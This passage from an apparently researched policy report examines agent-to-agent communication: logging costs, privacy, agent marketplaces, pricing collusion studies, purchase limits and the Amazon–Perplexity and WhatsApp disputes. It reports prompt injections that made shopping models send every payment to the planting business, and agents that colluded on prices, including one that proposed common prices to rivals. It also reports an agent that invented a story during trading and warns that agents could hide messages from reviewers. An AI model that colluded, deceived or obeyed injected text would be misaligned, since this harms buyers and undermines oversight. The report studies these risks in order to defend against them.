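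Reading it costs far more. If software flags 0.1% of the messages as suspicious, people have 200,000 a day to check. At two minutes each, that takes about 6,700 hours a day, so the provider would need nearly 1,200 full-time reviewers, allowing for weekends off. At $25 an hour, the reviewing would cost $5 million a month, or $5 per agent, a noticeable share of what a consumer might pay for a subscription.

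Reviewers would spend most of that effort on harmless messages. If one message in 100,000 were malicious and the software caught 90% of those, the 200,000 flagged messages would include 1,800 real attacks. A reviewer checking 240 messages a day would see about two attacks, and could easily miss one through boredom. Reid and colleagues describe the same danger more generally, as oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

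A second model could sort the flagged messages and pass only the worst tenth to people, cutting the number of reviewers needed each day to 83. This model would be reading text written to manipulate language models, so the provider should let it do nothing except mark messages as suspicious. An attacker might still persuade it to treat a message as safe. Reviewers and models also need to understand what they read, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents' communication could gradually become unintelligible to people or contain hidden messages.

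Few exchanges could wait for a reviewer in any case. The agents might settle the dinner in under a minute, so a reviewer who opened the log that afternoon would be too late to prevent a leak. Routine human review is a poor way to stop attacks on this scale. A log is more useful after someone reports harm, when an investigator can pull out the few hundred relevant messages.

### Privacy against safety

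An agent's messages can reveal a lot about its user. The messages about the dinner alone show where Joel lives, when he is away and who he is meeting, and other errands might involve a clinic, a bank or a lawyer. Each log also holds the other person's information. If Marta asks her own provider to delete the conversation, Joel's provider still has it, and she has no account there to request deletion from.

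Logs also leak, as Moltbook's stored private conversations did. The table shows how much data a thief would get from the million-agent provider under three policies, assuming 200 bytes of metadata per message.

| What the provider keeps | Storage | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Full messages for 180 days | 144 TB | 36 billion messages, or 36,000 per agent |
| Full messages for 7 days | 5.6 TB | 1.4 billion messages, or 1,400 per agent |
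| Metadata for 180 days | 7.2 TB | Who dealt with whom, when and how often, but no text |

Metadata would be enough to spot some attacks. If an agent that normally writes to five people a day suddenly sends 200 messages of the same length, it is probably infected with a worm, and the provider can pause it without reading the messages. But metadata won't show whether the agent gave away a password, and a single harmful message between two friends looks like any other. Metadata can also reveal sensitive information, such as a weekly exchange with a cancer clinic's booking agent.

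Keeping messages only briefly limits what can leak but makes it harder to investigate problems discovered later. A poisoned email can sit in an agent's memory for weeks before the agent retrieves it, and a victim may notice a theft only when a bank statement arrives. With a seven-day limit, the text that would explain either one would already be gone. A provider could keep full messages for a week and metadata for six months, and preserve the text of relevant conversations once someone reports a problem. It would still lose the text of any attack that nobody reported in the first week.

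Another compromise is to encrypt the stored text and decrypt it only after an incident. The provider could split the key with an independent body, so that neither could read the log alone. This protects users against curious employees and a thief who breaks into only one of the two. But someone has to define an incident and decide who may declare one, and a court could order both holders to cooperate. Every investigation also exposes innocent people who dealt with the suspect agent.

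Encryption between users is harder to reconcile with inspection and logging. A2A requires an encrypted connection, which protects a message in transit, but the agents at both ends can read it, and so can their providers if they host the agents. End-to-end encryption, in which only the users' own devices hold the keys, would prevent a company in the middle from inspecting or logging the text. It would stop the providers from reading messages only if the agents and their models ran on the users' own machines, since a model in a provider's cloud has to receive readable text. Anyone who connects a hosted agent to an encrypted chat therefore gives the provider a copy of what their friends write, perhaps without the friends knowing.

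When two agents run at home and communicate over an encrypted channel, the content of their messages can be logged only in those homes. Joel could look up what his agent had revealed and give the record to an investigator if he chose. But nobody could watch for a worm across thousands of such households, and a malicious user would not keep a log. Banning encryption to close that gap would expose everyone's private errands to inspect a few attacks, and the attackers could switch to software that ignored the ban.

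### When agents go around the protocol

Agents can communicate without A2A. If Joel's agent turns down a stranger's task, the stranger can email Joel instead, and the message will reach the same model if the agent reads his inbox. The email has no agent card, task status or signed statement of which agent wrote it. Mail services sign much of what they send. Such a signature can show that a message came from Marta's mail service, but not whether Marta, her agent or an intruder wrote it. Agents can also communicate through a web page, where the author may be even harder to identify and the two agents don't have to be online at the same time.

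Strict rules on A2A alone could therefore make matters worse by pushing exchanges into channels with fewer checks. An honest provider might use email instead because it is easier, and an attacker would choose whichever route had the weakest defences.

WeChat could steer agents towards an official channel because it controls its own app and can look for automated use. *荣耀YOYO与微信携手，A2A模式能否改写手机AI合作格局？* (王, 2026) describes a prototype phone, released in late 2025, whose assistant operated apps by reading the screen and imitating taps. WeChat, Alipay and several banks soon restricted the assistant. WeChat later gave phone makers' assistants the narrower A2A route, with authorisation on both sides. Steering agents is harder for a mail service, since an email from an agent can look exactly like one from a person.

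A website could admit agents that sign their requests while slowing or blocking other automated visitors, which would give honest providers a reason to sign. But an unsigned agent that controls a normal browser can pass for a human visitor, and stricter tests to catch it would also annoy or exclude real people.

Only the controls inside an agent's own software still work when the agent switches channels. The harness handles everything Joel's agent reads and sends, whether by A2A, email or web page. It can apply one allowlist to all of these channels, treat every outside message as untrusted, and keep a single log that Joel can search. A hosted provider can build this in for all its customers, but users who run an agent at home have to set it up themselves.

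## Agent marketplaces: what users gain when agents deal with each other, and what goes wrong

Buying and selling is the most obvious reason to let an agent deal with strangers' agents, and it is fairly easy to study because every deal has a price. The best evidence on what people would lose under a ban comes from a simulated market and a week of real trades between colleagues. Agents that set prices for sellers pose a separate problem, because they can keep prices high without exchanging any messages.

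### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for fictional customers and others sold for fictional restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as particular dishes, and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search a directory, ask businesses about prices and features, and pay for an offer. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

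The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's gain, U:

U = V × F − P

V is the order's value to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing, and P is the price. Suppose Marta's agent orders a meal that costs $20 on average, so V is $40. If it pays $18 at a restaurant with the outdoor seating she wanted, she gains $22. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses $18.

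The researchers compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest business that sells the right items. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 all beat that rule, even when they had to find businesses through an imperfect search. When the search instead returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total.

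The cheapest-business rule is a rough stand-in for a ban, since it uses information that a business might publish but not what an agent learns by asking. By that comparison, the conversations helped customers. However, a person can also phone a restaurant and ask about its seating, and no people shopped in the experiment, so it doesn't show how much better off customers were than if they had shopped for themselves.

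When the agents' search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led some models to contact worse matches.

Every model favoured the first offer to arrive. The agents accepted it in 60% to 100% of cases and seldom accepted the third, so the fastest business typically had 10 to 30 times the slowest one's chance of being chosen. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices. The marketplace could perhaps remove the advantage of speed by holding offers for a minute and delivering them together. The researchers did not test that, but they found that the stronger models had little preference for businesses at the top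 of a list of search results.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the agents by putting fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about rivals' hygiene, or prompt injections in their own descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were more vulnerable. A prompt injection often made them send every payment to the business that had planted it. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The marketplace can also filter the descriptions for all buyers.

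### A week of real trades

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack for a week without asking anyone to approve a deal. The employees later met to hand over the goods.

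The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But one agent bought its user the same kind of snowboard he already owned, and another made up a story about moving house.

Anthropic ran three more versions of the market at the same time, in which participants did not exchange the goods. In two of the four versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

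People with Haiku agents completed about two fewer deals each than people with Opus agents, and they got worse prices. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12% to 13% on each deal. The same lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku.

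The people with Haiku did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and Opus users rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, although Anthropic notes that a 2025 experiment by other researchers found that prompts matter.

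Human approval would therefore do little for people with weaker agents, because these users would approve a deal that looked fair to them. The marketplace might help them more by showing what similar items had sold for.

The $4,000 is the total amount that changed hands, so it doesn't measure what people would lose under a ban. The benefit of each trade is the difference between what the item was worth to its buyer and to its seller. Some of the trades might have happened anyway on an ordinary noticeboard, and Anthropic had no comparison group of people who haggled for themselves. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so they had much less reason to fear fraud than strangers would.

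The time savings are more convincing. Each person took part in 5.4 deals on average, as buyer or seller, after one short interview. Half of the items across the four versions sold for $12 or less, and few people would spend an evening negotiating over that. A ban would probably hurt small trades like these most, because they are worth making only if they take almost no effort.

### How sellers' agents keep prices high

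Some sellers already use language models to help set prices. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, China's largest second-hand marketplace, have adopted such tools. Competition authorities worry that the models will collude to keep prices higher than they would be under competition.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with two GPT-4 agents, each setting prices for a different competing firm. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its competitor was a machine.

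The demand formula shows why high prices can last. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × A / (A + B + 1)

units, where A = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and B = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25). The 1 represents customers who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs $1 to make.

If each firm charges whatever earns it the most given the other's price, both charge about $1.47 and earn $22.30 a round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93 and earn $33.75 from each. If both firms charge $1.93 and one cuts its price to $1.65, that firm earns $41.15 in that round. But if the other firm responds and both end up at $1.47, the first firm has gained $7.40 once and loses $11.45 in every later round. An agent that predicts this response earns more by keeping its price at $1.93.

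The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices typically ended above the competitive level with both. When the prompt told agents not to undermine profitability, profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower with the prompt that mentioned that lower prices increase sales volume. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2 in 2026.

They also tested whether reasoning about price wars caused the high prices. They reset the market to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by about four cents on average, so this reasoning raised prices slightly.

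A ban on messages between agents would have changed nothing in this experiment, because the agents sent none. They only needed to see each other's prices, which shops have to show to customers anyway.

Messages do let agents collude openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulation by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". A log or filter could catch a proposal like that, but when agents coordinate without messages, the only evidence is the prices they set.

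### When collusion weakens

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to test how much collusion depends on the sellers being alike. The researchers instructed the "patient" agents in the table to value long-term profit.

| Sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that seeks immediate profit | 10% |
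| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older type of learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A marketplace where hundreds of people sell similar bikes is therefore probably safe from this kind of collusion. The risk to buyers is greater when only two or three sellers stock what they want. The result for three sellers suggests that adding one more competitor doesn't always help.

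How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that chose a new price every round after reading the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds. An authority that inspected only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

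All these markets were simulations. The closest real-world evidence that Reid and colleagues cite is about older pricing software at German petrol stations, where margins rose by about 36% in local markets with two or three competitors.

### Warnings and fines

Telling agents not to collude seems to do little. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), the study behind a Cloud Security Alliance note of July 2026, simulated two firms that each decided how much of two products to make. The market was based on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which such firms divided the products between them instead of competing. The 2026 study used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and ran 90 trials under each set of rules.

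With no rules against collusion, 50% of trials ended in severe collusion. A ban in the agents' prompts reduced this only to 44%. In the third version, separate software monitored the firms' output for signs that they were dividing the market, then issued warnings, fines and suspensions, and severe collusion fell to 5.6%.

The fines ranged from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for when penalties should deter a firm that cares only about profit:

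p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that the software catches the firm, S is the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the earlier pricing example, collusion adds $11.45 a round. If the software catches half of such cases, the penalty must be at least $22.90.

The rules had to be enforced often, since 81 of the 90 trials led to at least one warning or penalty. Sellers could also learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger a fine. A real marketplace would have to avoid punishing sellers whose prices rise together because their costs have risen.

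Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the prompt about protecting profitability and in 29% with the other prompt. A warning in the prompt lowered prices somewhat. Deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that chose its prices at random worked best.

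The marketplace operator is well placed to watch for collusion because it sees every seller's prices. Sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to look for it, so Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's rules should require monitoring.

### Payment systems and limits on purchases

Payment companies have begun to build systems that let agents make purchases. Google developed its AP2 protocol with over 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. The protocol uses cryptographically signed authorisations called "mandates". Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce give the agent a token in place of the card number, so the shop never receives the number.

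A signed mandate can help settle a dispute about what the user authorised. Like the credentials used in A2A, it can't show whether someone has manipulated the agent. It also doesn't help at a shop that refuses to deal with agents.

Four restrictions suit trade in particular. An agent can be given a spending cap and required to get a person's approval for purchases above a threshold. A confirmation rule makes a deal binding only once both agents have stated the final terms in writing. A cooling-off period lets a person cancel for a set time afterwards.

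### A purchase above the limit

Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in its permissions system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

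The example gives no final price, so suppose it was $15,000.

| Restriction | Would it have caught the purchase? | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap, checked only at the start | No, because the agent still used the old limit | None |
| Spending cap, checked again before the deal | Yes, because $15,000 is above the current limit | Under a second |
| Human approval above $5,000 | Yes, if the person remembers the new limit | Until the person answers |
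| Confirmation of terms by both agents | Not by itself, because both would correctly confirm $15,000 | A few seconds |
| Cooling-off period | Yes, if the buyer notices in time | The whole period, if the seller waits before shipping |

Checking the cap again is the best fix, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't rely on anyone's attention. Ordinary software should run the check, because a model that has read a prompt injection might skip it. But the cap would not stop the agent from wasting $9,000 on the wrong servers, so a purchase that large still needs a person's approval.

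The approval threshold also has to be separate from the spending limit. If the company had required approval only for purchases above the limit, an agent still using the $20,000 figure would have bought the servers without asking.

Requiring user approval probably works better for purchases than for messages. In Project Deal, approving every deal would have meant about five prompts per person over the week, and asking only about deals above $12 would have roughly halved that. People can read that many prompts carefully, but they tend to stop paying attention when an agent asks about every step. The prompt should take the item, price and seller from the written confirmation, because a manipulated agent could describe the purchase misleadingly.

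A cooling-off period is harder to apply to everyday trade. Reid and colleagues do not suggest a length. A day would be reasonable for buying servers but useless for a dinner that evening. The seller also can't be sure of the sale until the period ends. If Joel's agent sold his car to a stranger, Joel might turn away other buyers before the stranger cancelled. An agent could also reserve ten bikes and cancel nine, so a marketplace would need to limit open orders or charge for cancellations.

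Reid and colleagues describe a market in which thousands of buyers' agents switch to the same seller after a small price cut. The seller then raises its price, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. A short delay before every transaction slows this cycle and gives people time to step in. The marketplace would have to impose the delay on everyone, because an agent that waited voluntarily could lose a good offer to one that did not.

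## Amazon and WhatsApp: companies that shut out other firms' AI

Besides slowing every agent down, a marketplace can refuse to deal with some firms' agents, as Amazon has done with shopping agents and Meta did with chatbots on WhatsApp. Neither dispute is purely about agents talking to agents, because Perplexity's shopping agent read pages and pressed buttons in a shop built for people, and the WhatsApp chatbots answered people who had written to them. But Marta's and Joel's agents also depend on somebody's shop, mail service or messaging app, and its owner could exclude them by the same means and for the same stated reasons.

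### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent, the Assistant. If a user asks it to buy a pushchair, it will log in to the user's Amazon account, compare products and place the order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms.

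Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. Under the federal law, a company can sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company whose users had given it their Facebook logins. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the court held that Facebook could revoke that access even if its users objected, and that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing after Facebook told it to stop.

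The argument was therefore about who was entering Amazon's computers. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), Perplexity described the Assistant as a browser feature that acts for the user, and Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers steer it. Perplexity also told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined.

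On 9 March 2026, the district court barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended that order and then overturned it on 4 August. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, because Perplexity never contacts Amazon directly. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser carries them out on the user's computer. Power Ventures' own systems, by contrast, had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent, according to McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

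Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. They thought its argument that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product was weak and abstract, and they found its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as writing that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The judges were ruling on what Amazon had filed at an early stage, and their decision does not establish that shopping agents are safe. In Microsoft's simulated market, some models sent every payment to a business that had planted instructions in its own description. Outside sellers write much of the text on Amazon's product pages and could try the same thing.

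On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

### From hacking law to contract law

The ruling covered only the two anti-hacking laws. In a footnote, the judges said Amazon could still regulate access to its site through its terms of service. Amazon soon did so, blocking Muse from 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The Perplexity case is now back in the district court.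 Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

Amazon objected that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because it keeps them in secure storage that the agent can use without reading. Both claims about login details could be true, since an agent can store a password without giving its model access to it. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is a commercial objection rather than a security one.

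Muse may have less legal protection than Comet. Muse runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so its requests presumably reach Amazon without passing through the user's machine, and the appeals court did not decide whether a company that operates this way is itself accessing the site. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk if they do not relay requests through the customer's computer. The law may therefore give more protection to the design that is worse for the user's security, because an isolated computer in the cloud keeps a hijacked agent away from the files on the user's own machine.

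Contract law also shifts some of the risk to customers, who accepted the terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on the ruling alongside McCarthy, fears that people could accidentally become liable unless they check each site's rules before visiting. If Marta's agent compared 40 restaurants, she would have to read 40 sets of terms. Goldman also acknowledges that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that operators need some power to exclude visitors to fend off attacks, though he expects them to claim more power than they need.

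### WhatsApp's rule against chatbots

Businesses such as travel agents connect their software to WhatsApp through its business interface to deal with customers. AI companies used the same interface to let people message their assistants on WhatsApp, including ChatGPT and smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms that would ban other firms' general-purpose assistants from 15 January 2026, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp.

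The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* explains that the ban applied to companies whose main service was AI. A travel agent could keep a bot that answered questions about bookings, but a company whose product was the bot had to leave WhatsApp. A WhatsApp spokesperson quoted by Pinsent Masons said chatbots had put "a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support".

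The load on WhatsApp's systems is a poor justification for the rule, because a large airline's bot might send far more messages than a small start-up's assistant, yet only the start-up would be excluded. A cap on messages would have dealt with the load directly. Figures from WhatsApp on the assistants' share of its traffic would show how serious the strain was.

### The competition cases

Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. On 25 November 2025 it widened the case to cover the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, and later imposed temporary orders. Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures* reports that the authorities in Italy and Brazil secured exemptions that let people there keep using other chatbots. WhatsApp could evidently carry rival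 assistants in two large countries. This weakens the argument about load, though it does not prove that WhatsApp could have carried them everywhere.

The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case in December 2025 and told Meta in February that it intended to intervene. On 4 March 2026, Meta let the rivals back in for a fee. The Commission decided that the fee had in practice the same effect as the ban. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that rivals could not afford it. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta offered a free month in May.

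On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) gives three grounds: WhatsApp appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe, Meta appeared to have abused that position by closing an interface it had previously opened to others, and there was an urgent need to prevent serious damage to competition in a fast-growing market. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

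Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored real access (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

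These findings are provisional, and the Commission has to meet the full standard of proof in the main case. In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, Steptoe expects the result to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive. Meta can reasonably argue that they don't need it, since anyone with a phone can install ChatGPT's own app. Interim orders can also fail. In 2001 the Commission imposed one on IMS Health, a supplier of medical sales data, but a court suspended it within months.

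### How a company enforces a ban

A ban in the terms of service has no effect on an agent until the company can identify it or persuade its provider to stop. The table lists the main ways to do either.

| Method | How it works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the provider | Amazon asks Meta to remove its shop from Muse | A provider that refuses, as Meta did |
| Loss of an access key | WhatsApp disconnects a chatbot company from its business interface | An agent that uses a person's ordinary account |
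| Refusal of declared agents | A site turns away software that gives an agent's name or signature | An agent that does not declare itself |
| Detection | A site looks for addresses in data centres, odd browser settings, or very fast and regular clicks | An agent that works at human speed in the user's own browser |
| Account block | A site suspends the customer's account | A customer who opens another account |

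WhatsApp's business interface is the easiest of these to control, because every company that uses it has to register, but it is hard to decide which companies offer AI as their main service. The rule also did not cover the agents that worry security researchers most. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home can link it to a personal WhatsApp account without using the business interface.

Detection on an open website is much less certain. Comet is hard to spot because its requests come from the customer's own computer and account. Amazon alleged in its complaint that it had blocked Comet in August 2025, and that within a day Perplexity released an update that evaded the block. Muse is probably easier to recognise, since its traffic comes from Meta's cloud. We know from the notices customers saw that Amazon catches some Muse sessions, but not how many it misses or how many human shoppers it stops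 by mistake.

At a large online shop, even a small error rate could block many human customers. Suppose a site has 10 million visits a day, 1% of them from agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents but wrongly flags 1% of the people. If the site blocked everyone flagged, it would block more people (99,000) than agents (90,000). It could block fewer people by acting only on strong signals, but it would then let more agents through.

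The methods work best against agents that identify themselves or run in a known company's cloud, and those agents usually have a provider that can investigate a complaint. A careless hobbyist or a fraudster using an ordinary browser is more likely to get past them.

### When the operator has its own agent

Amazon and Meta both offer assistants that compete with those they excluded. Amazon has Alexa and Rufus, and Meta has Meta AI. Meta kept rivals off WhatsApp, and its own Muse later lost access to Amazon.

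A customer who buys through Muse no longer sees Amazon's recommendations and may come to think of Meta as the place to shop. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, treats this competition for customers as the central issue in the dispute. A company in Amazon's position would gain from excluding a rival's agent even if the agent were perfectly safe, so its security claims need independent evidence.

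Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which they said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a fair argument for an ordinary shop, because a restaurant that leaves one delivery app loses only some orders and diners can eat somewhere else. The argument is weaker for a company so large that an agent is of little use without it. Requiring agents to get permission from each store also favours big providers. Meta can negotiate with Amazon, but a start-up whose agent shops at 5,000 stores could not negotiate 5,000 agreements.

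Nobody has reliably estimated the harm to competition. Ribera mentioned that Europe has about 6,700 AI start-ups, but few of them will have depended on WhatsApp. Users lose more directly, because where an operator admits only its own agent, a person who prefers another one has to do the task by hand, and small errands are often not worth doing that way.

### The same conditions for every agent

Instead of excluding other firms' agents, an operator could admit any agent that meets published rules on identity, volume and safety, and hold its own agent to the same rules. The table applies this approach to the concerns that Amazon and Meta raised.

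| Concern | Condition for every agent | Would it meet the concern? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hides that it is software | Sign each request with the provider's key | Yes for providers that comply; a ban misses the others too |
| The agent stores passwords | Use a login token that permits shopping only and that the customer can cancel | Largely, but the shop has to build the token system |
| Chatbots overload the service | Keep to the same message cap, or pay the same cost-based charge | Yes, and more directly than a ban |
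| The agent may choose a poor product | Show the customer the item and price before buying | Partly, and the customer bears the remaining risk |
| The agent bypasses personalised pages | None | No, but this is not a security concern |

Admitting agents on conditions would probably lead more of them to identify themselves than banning them would. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants to be free to refuse those that do, so a provider that expects a refusal has good reason not to identify its agent. Guaranteed admission for signed requests would remove that reason. Neither dispute has tested this. The nearest example is WeChat's official route for phone makers' assistants, though WeChat still decides what that route allows.

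A signature would not stop prompt injection, so the site would still need spending limits and a way to suspend an agent quickly. If a worm spread through Muse, Amazon should be able to cut it off within minutes. To keep Amazon from using this power as a de facto ban on Muse, a rule could require it to give Meta its evidence, restore access once Meta had fixed the fault, and suspend Rufus if it had the same fault.

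Rules that look equal can still exclude rivals. Suppose WhatsApp charged every company two cents a message. A shop that sends a customer three order notices a month would pay six cents. A company whose AI assistant sends a user 30 messages a day would pay $18 a month, which is close to what many people pay for an AI subscription. Meta could charge Meta AI the same fee, but it would be paying itself. Basing the fee on what it costs WhatsApp to carry a message would avoid most of this problem, if someone outside Meta could check the figures.

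The operator's own agent is also hard to compare with an outside agent. Rufus is part of Amazon's shop and doesn't need to log in from outside, so a rule about stored passwords wouldn't burden Amazon. Amazon could also write a safety test that only its own design passes. An independent body could write the test or hear complaints about it, but changes would then be slower when a new attack appears.

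A small site may spend more on running such a scheme than the agents are worth, and refusing them does little harm to competition because people can go elsewhere. A local forum for cancer patients, for example, could reasonably bar every agent, including any that its own host sells.

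## Governments: existing law, new bills and official guidance

A government can bind shops, messaging apps and agent providers at once, while Amazon and Meta can set terms only for their own services. As of December 2026, none of the main AI, consumer or privacy laws in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom specifically limited when one consumer's agent may communicate with another's, though several affected such communication indirectly. China is harder to sum up because its authorities also regulate through notices to particular sectors, but its best-known restriction on consumer agents concerns where people may run OpenClaw.

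### What the laws in force cover

The table separates what each law requires from what a regulator or court might read into it.

| Law | What the text requires | What someone could read into it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure | A system that deals directly with people must let them know it is an AI | A duty to disclose even if an agent reads the message first |
| EU AI Act, record-keeping | High-risk systems must log events automatically, once the postponed duty applies | Very little for ordinary consumer agents |
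| EU AI Act, most capable models | Providers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks | A duty to stop worms from spreading through millions of agents |
| US state contract law | Two programs can form a contract that no person has reviewed | General acceptance that agents may trade with each other |
| US robocall law | Most calls to mobile phones that use an artificial voice need prior consent | A limit on agents that telephone strangers |
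| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Businesses may not use unfair or deceptive practices | A duty to keep promises about isolating an agent |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Companies must use only the personal data a task needs, and keep it secure | Limits on what an agent may tell a stranger's agent |
| China's labelling rules | AI-generated content must carry labels, including machine-readable ones | A way for agents to recognise each other's text |

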